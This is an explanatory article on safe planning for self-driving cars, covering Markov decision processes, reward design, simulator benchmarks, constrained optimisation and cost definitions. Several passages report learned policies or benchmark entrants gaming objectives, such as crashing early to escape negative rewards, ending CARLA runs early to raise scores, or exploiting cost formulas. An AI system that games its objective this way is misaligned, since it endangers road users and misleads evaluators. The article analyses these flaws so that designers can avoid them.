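# Safe decision-making for self-driving cars: constrained optimisation and its alternatives

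## What does a self-driving car decide, and how are driving policies trained and tested?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design as a chain of modules, and notes that some newer systems train all the stages together as a single network. In the modular design, perception turns camera images and lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, and a planner chooses what the car should do. A controller then converts the plan into motion the car can physically carry out.

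Research on safe decision-making focuses mainly on the planner. The planner's rule is called a policy. It is usually a neural network, and it maps what the car knows about its situation to an action or a planned path. The ego vehicle is the car the policy controls, as opposed to the traffic around it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a minor road, approaching a crossroads without traffic lights, and its route turns left across the main road, where several cars are coming. The planner's input is the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles, and usually a map and a route. Its output can take several forms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes junction policies that choose among manoeuvres such as wait, pass or yield, and others that set steering and acceleration directly. For lane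 changes, some policies pick a trajectory for a separate module to follow. Direct control gives the policy more freedom, but small differences in the input can then make the commands fluctuate sharply.

### The junction as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model for a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has five parts: states, actions, transitions, a reward and a discount factor. The free simulator highway-env includes the left turn above as an MDP, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* gives a concrete value for nearly every part.

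The state describes the scene at one moment. In highway-env, it includes the position, velocity and heading of up to 15 vehicles. The actions are slower, hold and faster, which move the ego vehicle between target speeds of 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second; the simulator handles the steering. Transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. The next state is uncertain here because new cars appear at random and their drivers vary. The "Markov" assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

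The reward is a number that scores each step. By default a collision scores −5 and arrival scores +1, while speed earns between 0 (at 7 metres per second or less) and 1 (at 9). The episode ends on a collision, on arrival or after 13 seconds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

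An example with simplified timings shows how these parts determine a decision. Suppose γ is 0.9 and crossing takes three steps worth 1 each, the last of them for arrival. Going at once returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Waiting two steps for a gap earns nothing during the wait and delays the same three rewards, so it returns 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 2.20. A collision in the second step, with a penalty of 5, returns 1 − (0.9 × 5) = −3.5. If waiting removes the danger entirely, going at once still has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a collision is below about 8%. That risk would be unacceptable on a real road. The threshold is this high because of the weights, which combine danger and progress in one sum.

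Designers therefore choose rewards carefully. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page recommends simple rewards based on speed and collisions, and letting the policy learn habits such as keeping a safe distance. It also advises against negative rewards in general, because a policy that loses points at every step can do better by crashing early to end the episode. The junction's default settings don't follow this advice and keep the −5 reward.

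A self-driving car can observe only part of its situation. A parked van can hide a cyclist, and no sensor measures whether an approaching driver means to yield. Researchers therefore extend the model to a partially observable MDP, in which the policy receives observations that only partly reveal the true state and must act on what is likely given those observations.

### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The policy acts, the simulator gives the next state and a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher returns more likely. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded human drivers, so the designer doesn't have to write a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the human's action as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning can find manoeuvres that no recording contains, which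 is why Li and colleagues think it could eventually outperform human drivers. However, it optimises the reward as written, even if the designer made mistakes in it.

Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy is called the "actor". After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate for the state, V(s), with a better-informed one, r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. Suppose the critic's estimate at a junction is 2.0. The car edges forward and receives no reward, and the critic's estimate for the new state is only 1.0 because a van is now close. With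 γ = 0.9, the new figure is 0 + (0.9 × 1.0) = 0.9, which is 1.1 below the old one. The algorithm therefore lowers the critic's estimate for the first state and makes edging forward there less likely. A critic can estimate future cost, a separate score for danger, in the same way.

Training can be online or offline. In online training, the policy keeps driving and the algorithm learns from the results. Because those results include crashes, online training is mostly confined to simulators, although Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Kendall and others in which a modified Renault Twizy learned to keep its lane on 250 metres of real road. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings instead. Behaviour cloning, a form of imitation, also learns from recordings, but it copies good and bad actions alike, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses rewards to favour the better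 ones.

All of these methods can suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained an imitation policy on Las Vegas data alone and scored how closely its plans matched human driving in four cities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy scored 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. A policy can also cause the shift itself. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that human drivers take, where the recordings contain fewer examples to learn from, so the next error tends to be larger. In offline reinforcement learning, distribution shift also affects the critic, because it has to estimate the value of actions that no driver in the recordings took.

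### The test beds and their scores

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from five simulators. They differ in what they simulate and how they score it, so a result from one rarely carries over to another.

highway-env is the simplest. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists ten small tasks, among them merging, roundabouts and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The score is normally the reward itself, a speed term minus a collision penalty.

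The simulator in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) adds realistic vehicle physics and can generate endless maps by combining standard road blocks at random. It can also import maps from real recordings, and it includes a safe reinforcement learning task with broken-down vehicles and traffic cones scattered on the road. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes the default reward, which counts distance gained and a little for speed, with +10 for arriving and −5 for a crash or for leaving the road. The simulator separately reports a cost of 1 for each crash or departure from the road, so researchers can limit danger without changing the reward.

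CARLA renders towns in three dimensions, with weather, pedestrians and simulated cameras and lidar, so it can test perception and planning together. It is popular for reinforcement learning. In about 100 papers that used it, Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80% relied on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how traffic evolves. Its public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty as

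P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ counts the infractions of each type and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 100 / 2.1, or about 48 out of 100.

This formula dates from March 2025. Under the old one, the penalty grew exponentially, and the CARLA team found that entrants could raise their scores by ending the run partway. If infractions accumulate at a steady rate, the score under the old formula peaks at some distance and then falls, whereas under the new one it keeps rising to the end of the route. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

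nuPlan starts each test from a real scene, taken from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It supplies the planner with tracked objects, and its score has two layers. The first is a weighted average: 5 points for keeping enough time to collision (the time until two vehicles would meet at their present speeds), 5 for progress, 4 for respecting the speed limit and 2 for comfort. The simulator then multiplies that average by a set of pass marks, so an at-fault collision halves the score or reduces it to zero, as does driving against traffic. Leaving the drivable area, or making no real progress, reduces it to zero. A car that passes everything except time to collision still gets 11/16, or 0.69. A near miss is therefore far cheaper than a crash.

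*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) also replays real scenes, recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. It is built for speed and does not simulate cameras or lidar. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the first second sets the starting positions. Waymax reports separate figures, such as the share of runs with a collision, the share that leave the road, and progress relative to the human driver, so readers have to weigh them themselves.

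### Open loop, closed loop and the behaviour of other traffic

An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with the path the human driver took, moment by moment, but the car never follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so each decision changes the situation the policy faces next. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with separate open-loop and closed-loop tasks.

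Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, with a planner that follows the lane centre and sets its speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an old formula that uses the desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in the open-loop test, against 0.30 for the IDM planner. In closed loop the IDM planner scored higher, with 0.73 against 0.68 when the other cars followed their recordings, and 0.76 against 0.67 when they could respond. Learned planners have since improved a great deal. *CaRL* (2025) scored 91.3 and 90.6 out of 100 in the same two traffic modes, on a different set of scenes, close behind a rule-based planner at over 92. The older result still matters for reading the literature, because resemblance to a human driver's path is weak evidence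 that a policy can drive.

Closed-loop tests differ in how the other vehicles behave. Non-reactive traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it, and the test records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle, usually by the IDM formula. This removes many of these false collisions but can make the test too easy, since the cars behind will always brake.

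To measure the effect on training, Fu and colleagues trained one reinforcement learning policy among reactive cars and another among replayed ones. The policy trained among reactive cars collided in 6.5% of runs against reactive cars and 25.2% against replayed cars. Some of the extra collisions must be artefacts of replay, but the policy trained among replayed cars collided in only 8.7% of runs in the same replay test, so most of the gap comes from training. The researchers' explanation is that a policy learns little about avoiding other cars if they always stop for it.

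Reactive traffic can also be the harder test. One imitation planner in the *CaRL* comparison scored 90 with replayed traffic but 83 with reactive traffic, which was unlike its training data. The formula also responds only to the vehicle directly ahead, so it poorly represents how drivers negotiate a junction, and nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings even in reactive mode. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a traffic model learned from real driving. With the same planner, collisions involving the ego vehicle fell from 2.33% to 1.45%, and the spread of times to collision came closer to that in the recordings. A closed-loop score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the other cars were driven, especially at junctions, where the outcome depends on who gives way.

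### Four approaches to safety

Researchers have tried four main ways of making such policies safe. Constrained optimisation maximises the policy's reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit. Imitation learning copies human drivers, who already avoid most accidents. A policy can also estimate its own uncertainty and drive more cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a better policy from recorded driving, which avoids the dangers of trial and error. These approaches overlap, and many systems combine them. Constrained optimisation is standard in research on safe reinforcement learning, but not necessarily at the companies that put cars on the road.

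## Why write safety as a constraint instead of a penalty?

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract points from the reward when they happen. In the left turn described earlier, that made a collision risk of up to about 8% worth taking, although no designer chose that figure. With a constraint, the designer scores danger separately from the reward, as what is called a cost, and directly sets the highest acceptable amount.

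### What published penalties allowed

For the best-known audit of driving rewards, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so the researchers wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

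They then estimated the undiscounted return of three imaginary drives, in which the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. They could compare the drives under nine of the ten reward functions; in the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible.

Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions. The reward in the original CARLA paper, for example, gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earned about 501 points and staying parked earned none. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, so the count for road driving is six out of eight.

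For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated how reliable a car had to be before driving scored better than staying parked. If p is the probability that a drive succeeds, the two options are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

At this indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, plus the half drive that ended in the crash. The distance per collision is therefore

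(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

One of the two reward functions, from a study of junctions with blocked views, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put until time ran out. Driving and staying put therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. On a route of about 20 metres, a car that covered more than 110 metres per collision scored better by driving than by staying parked.

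The figure was about one kilometre for the strictest of the nine reward functions, which came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The researchers took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. A policy could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers and still score better than a parked car under the LeTS-Drive reward. The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. They also describe how much crashing the reward functions allowed, not how often the trained cars crashed, since a policy will still avoid a collision when doing so loses little reward.

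The weights were low partly because researchers chose them by trial and error. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. Heavy penalties can also prevent learning. Early in training a policy crashes often, so with a large penalty its best option is to stay still, and it then gets no practice at driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the driving improves.

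No one seems to have repeated this count on newer reward functions. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers still added their terms together and set the collision penalty by hand. They found no general method for validating a driving reward except Knox and colleagues' manual checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) has since proposed describing the reward as a state machine, so that before training starts, a verification program can search for cases where other rewards make up for unsafe behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's.

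Recent work has mixed results on the parked-car test. The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. It passes the test because a drive that ends in a crash scores below a parked car. But driving scores better than parking once 43% of drives succeed and the rest crash (0.75/1.75). The simulation also continues after a crash, so a car that hits another and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and increases the penalty with speed. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is stricter. A collision at any point in a 3.2-second stretch replaces the whole return for that stretch with −5, so progress before the crash can't offset it. Even with this reward,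 a car can score higher by accepting a small chance of losing 5 in exchange for a faster drive.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a cost limit d to an ordinary MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The problem is then to find the policy π that will

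maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

A constraint rules out any policy whose expected cost is above d, however much progress the policy makes. Below that limit, cost doesn't affect the ranking, so a policy with half the permitted cost ranks no higher for it unless the reward also includes a term for safety.

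To solve such a problem, researchers usually turn it back into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as solving an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc, which is the penalty formulation. The two formulations therefore differ in how λ gets its value. The designer picks λ in advance when using a penalty, but with a constraint the designer picks the cost limit d, and the training algorithm raises λ when cost is above d and lowers it when cost is below.

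### A junction with two ways of driving

Suppose a car can cross a junction in only two ways. Assertive driving earns a reward of 10 per trip at an expected cost of 0.20. Cautious driving earns 4 at a cost of 0.02. The limit d is 0.05. (These costs are far too high for a real road, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

Always driving assertively breaks the limit of 0.05, while always driving cautiously stays below it. If the car drives assertively on a fraction q of trips and cautiously on the rest, its expected cost is 0.02 + 0.18q, which reaches the limit when q is one sixth. The best policy is therefore to drive assertively on one trip in six, chosen at random, which gives an expected reward of 4 + 6/6 = 5 per trip.

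No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. Moving from cautious to assertive driving gains 6 in reward and adds 0.18 in cost, so the two score the same when the penalty per unit of cost is 6/0.18 = 33.3, which is the Lagrange multiplier. With any lower penalty, the best policy is always to drive assertively, and with any higher penalty, it is always to drive cautiously.

| Penalty per unit of cost | Score for assertive driving | Score for cautious driving | Best policy under the penalty | Expected cost |
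|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.6 | always assertive | 0.20 |
| 33.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | every mixture ties | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 3.0 | always cautious | 0.02 |

A fixed penalty can also fail to keep the car within the limit when conditions change. Suppose better brakes halve the cost of assertive driving to 0.10. With a penalty of 50, assertive driving now scores 10 − 5 = 5 and cautious driving still scores 3, so the car switches to assertive driving. The better brakes therefore raise its expected cost from 0.02 to 0.10, twice the limit. A constraint would also let the car drive assertively more often, but would keep its expected cost at or below 0.05.

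Penalty weights are hard to tune for the same reason. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight sets a rate of exchange, so a designer has to train with a weight to find out what level of danger it produces. They tested this on a classifier, not a driving policy, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Of 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest gave averages of at most 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. When training adjusted the multiplier instead, 15 of the 20 step sizes tried for it reached the target. Accuracy was 84%, against 74% with the penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

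They also argue that constraints make companies easier to hold accountable. Anyone can check a stated limit against test results, and a company that relaxes that limit has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes safety just as much but can look like routine tuning.

However, the random choice in the best policy is awkward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a technical blog post, points out that randomised decisions are hard to explain and account for, and gives autonomous driving as an example. A company would struggle to defend a crash that happened because this was the one trip in six when the car drove assertively. Without randomness, the best policy at this junction is always to be cautious, and any penalty above 33.3 produces that too. On real roads, a non-random policy has more options, such as being assertive where the view is clear and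 cautious elsewhere. But the post also shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

With many states and actions, finding the right mixture takes more than one line of algebra. The standard tool is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

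x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, and adding the results, gives (1 − γ)J(π). The same holds for cost. Reward and cost are therefore both linear in x, and the CMDP becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d

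and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

with every x(s, a) at least 0. Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in state s′. The equation for each state makes the books balance: time spent in a state has to come from starting there or from arriving there. To recover the policy, divide x(s, a) by the total for that state, which gives the probability of choosing a in s.

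For the junction, the programme has two unknowns, the shares of assertive trips (x₁) and cautious trips (x₂). It maximises 10x₁ + 4x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0.20x₁ + 0.02x₂ ≤ 0.05. The solution is x₁ = 1/6 and x₂ = 5/6.

The starting probabilities ρ matter more in a CMDP than in an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a CMDP may not, because easy starts can offset hard ones in the average. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the tempting action in the harder state counts against the constraint. If 60% of runs start in that state, the best policy avoids that action a third of the time. If 80% do, it has to avoid it three quarters of the time. A driving policy trained for one mix of trips may therefore break its limit on another.

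A linear programme is impractical for real driving because it needs every transition probability and one unknown for each pair of state and action. Fifteen vehicles, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, already make 10³⁰ states. Driving researchers train neural networks instead, but the linear structure explains why the Lagrangian is a sound basis for training them.

### Zero duality gap

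For each price λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. This number is never below the best reward achievable within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit loses nothing from the λ term. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest one. At the junction,

g(λ) = max(10 − 0.15λ, 4 + 0.03λ)

This is 7 at λ = 20 and 5.5 at λ = 50. Its lowest value, at λ = 33.3, is 5, which equals the reward of the best policy.

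The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable reward. In many optimisation problems the gap is above zero, so no penalty weight recovers the true optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Cautious driving meets the second condition at the junction.

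The proof relies on occupancy measures. For any two cost limits, the average of the best policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's reward and cost are the averages of the originals. The best reward at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards. This means the curve of best reward against cost limit is concave, so it may flatten as the limit rises but never gets steeper. A standard theorem then shows that the duality gap is zero. At the junction, the curve is a straight line from a reward of 4 at d = 0.02 to 10 at d = 0.20.

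Neural networks can't represent every possible policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within an error ε, the resulting occupancy measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, but a flexible enough network can still make the error as small as desired. The bound applies to the closest policy the network can represent, which training may not find.

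### A problem that no weighting solves

Even with zero duality gap, the right penalty isn't always enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, shows why with the example of a monitoring robot that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much as possible in R₀. Tossing a fair coin to choose each move solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

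Suppose weights replace the two requirements, so that the robot earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves half for R₁ and R₂ together, but the requirements add up to two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot does best by staying in that weight's region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so all policies do equally well, whether or not they meet the requirements.

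The theorem still holds here. With both weights at 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for every policy. This is the share of time that the best policy spends in R₀, so the optimal multipliers give the right value. But the best policy gets the same score as many policies that break the requirements, so maximising the Lagrangian isn't enough to find it. The junction has the same problem at 33.3. Such ties are common in CMDPs, because an ordinary MDP always has a non-random optimal policy, while the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise.

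Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. They add the multipliers, λ, to the policy's input alongside the state, and train the policy to do well for every value of λ. While operating, the robot updates λ at regular intervals according to how far it has fallen short of or exceeded its requirements, so λ keeps a record of past shortfalls.

At the junction, the update after each trip would be

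λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − 0.05))

where η is a step size. Below 33.3 the car drives assertively, which raises λ by 0.15η per trip on average. Above 33.3 it drives cautiously, which lowers λ by 0.03η. Five cautious trips balance one assertive trip, so over time the car is assertive on one trip in six, without tossing a coin.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that this procedure meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's score can be from its target. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with a margin, and that each interval gives unbiased estimates of performance. They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met these requirements in all 100 test runs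 of 200,000 steps each.

A guarantee that holds only in the long run may take too many trips to be useful for a car. If λ starts at zero and η is 1, the junction car makes about 222 assertive trips before λ reaches 33.3. Raising η to 10 cuts this to about 22, but it also loosens the guarantee on reward. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, B is 0.95, and the guarantee goes from within 0.45 of the best reward to within 4.5, when the best is only 5. Starting λ at a high value would avoid the dangerous early trips, but the car would still learn about its safety from its own collisions and would drive more boldly after a lucky run without any.

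### The case for penalties

Penalties are simpler because they need only one score and work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Constrained training adds a multiplier that can oscillate or fail to settle, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Meeting a limit in training also doesn't guarantee meeting it on new roads, though penalties have the same weakness. Penalties can also produce good drivers. CaRL scored above 90 on nuPlan after learning from a simple reward with no cost limit.

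A well-chosen penalty weight can often produce the same policy as a limit. Paternain and colleagues note that varying the weights gives the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost as varying the limits. The junction was a hard case because it offered only two driving styles. Adding a moderate style that earns 7 at a cost of 0.05 changes this. Going from cautious to moderate gains 3 in reward for an extra cost of 0.03, a ratio of 100, and going from moderate to assertive gains 3 for an extra 0.15, a ratio of 20. Any penalty weight between 20 and 100 now makes moderate driving the best choice, and it meets the limit exactly with no randomness. The more intermediate styles are available, the closer a penalty can come to any given limit, but the designer still has to find the right weight.

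Penalty weights don't have to be arbitrary either. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, including the risk of death. Government agencies already put a price on that risk when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. The public could examine the justification for a penalty set this way. The penalty would also keep rewarding safety improvements, whereas a constraint stops doing so once the policy is within its limit.

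Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that aren't negotiable. By that rule, designers could use weights to trade comfort against speed, and a constraint to keep collisions under a limit. Someone then has to set the limit and decide what counts towards it.

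## How is a driving task written as a constrained problem, and who sets the limit?

The limit d is a single number, but how much danger it allows depends on the rest of the problem: the state, the actions, the reward, the cost, the discount factor and the episode length. Researchers fix all of these before training starts, and two teams that define them differently can use the same d but allow very different levels of danger.

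### State, actions and reward

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical formulation, in which a car crosses a junction without traffic lights in the highway-env simulator. The state contains the car's motion and the position, speed and heading of other vehicles from 70 metres ahead to 30 metres behind. An oncoming car closing at 19 metres per second enters this range less than four seconds before the two cars would meet, so the policy can't respond to it any earlier.

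Simulators usually supply these figures without error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), vehicle positions come directly from CARLA, and the only sensor registers collisions. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a highway study, also assumes exact knowledge of the four nearest vehicles. If a policy only just meets its limit under these conditions, planning errors alone have used up the whole allowance. On a real road, crashes caused by perception errors would also count towards that limit.

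The policies in the junction and overtaking studies set steering and acceleration directly. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a study of lane changes, instead uses five manoeuvres: left, right, faster, slower and hold. Other planners output a whole trajectory, so several seconds of movement can be checked at once.

The available actions also determine which limits a policy can meet. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), the policy only steers, while a separate controller regulates speed. That suits the task of getting round an obstacle about 40 metres ahead on a slippery road. At 15 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car needs about 38 metres to stop, so braking alone leaves almost no margin. If the obstacle were further away, braking would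 be the obvious solution, but the policy could not choose it.

Liu and colleagues leave danger out of the reward, which scores only speed and smooth control. Leng and colleagues include a collision penalty of 50 in the reward, against 100 for arriving, and also constrain danger. The lane-change and emergency studies likewise count collisions in both the reward and the constraint. The penalty in the reward still encourages safer driving once the policy is within its limit, but it brings back the problem of choosing a penalty weight.

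### What should count as danger?

A cost of 1 per collision is easy to interpret, but a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres incurs no cost. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed collision penalty also treats a minor bump like a high-speed crash into a pedestrian. One remedy they describe multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed at impact. A crash at 10 metres per second then counts 67 times as much as one at 1 metre per second. If this penalty were used as the cost, 67 crashes at the lower speed would use up as much of the allowance as one at the higher speed, regardless of whom the car hit.

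Time to collision gives a warning before impact. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer it to distance because a small value usually means the car must react at once. But a car three metres behind a lorry and travelling at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. A policy can therefore satisfy any limit on time to collision by matching the lorry's speed, even at a distance that leaves no time to react when the lorry brakes.

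Distance margins catch this kind of tailgating. The lane-change study uses time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, with a threshold of 1.2 seconds:

c = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 × speed))

At 20 metres per second, a gap of 24 metres has a cost of 0 and a gap of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5. The formula applies to vehicles behind as well as in front, and always uses the ego vehicle's speed. If another driver follows 12 metres behind, the ego vehicle can cut its cost from 0.5 to 0 by slowing to 10 metres per second, as long as the gap stays the same. The formula therefore favours braking hard in front of a tailgater, which is dangerous.

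*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) combines distance and closing speed in one index, and assigns a cost when the index doesn't fall fast enough. The cost can be negative, but no lower than −0.1 per step. This floor is meant to keep the policy from becoming highly conservative, since it could otherwise keep lowering its cost by dropping further back. However, negative costs still offset positive ones, so ten safe steps at −0.1 cancel out one dangerous step with a cost of 1, ignoring the discount.

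A graded risk field produces a cost at almost every step. Liu and colleagues place bell-shaped zones of risk around other vehicles and the road edges, and add 5 to the cost for a collision and 5 for a lane violation. Their best policy had an average cost of 11.3 per run in medium traffic and crashed in 2.2% of runs. Collisions therefore contributed only about 0.11 of the 11.3, so a limit on the total mainly restricts how close the car gets to other vehicles. Because the two penalties are equal, swerving out of the lane to avoid a crash does not reduce their sum.

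Leng and colleagues predict collisions instead. They project every vehicle forward, enlarge the outlines by 20% to 50% to allow for error, and add a cost for each overlap, weighted by the ego vehicle's speed. The projection assumes that other drivers keep their present speed and rate of turn, so a driver who is about to yield looks like a threat. They then divide the total by the number of vehicles nearby, so a predicted collision counts for less in heavy traffic. With ten vehicles nearby, it adds a tenth of the cost it would add with one.

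The emergency study bases its cost on a learned estimate of how badly the car will break its safety margins later, even if it responds as well as it can. The cost is 0 while the car can still stay safe and rises to 1 as the predicted violation grows. With the car's present margin in place of this estimate, the policy still avoided every collision in simulation, but it got past the obstacle and reached its target in only 70% of runs, compared with 100% using the estimate. The estimate's accuracy depends on its data, which came from more than 300 runs by five professional drivers.

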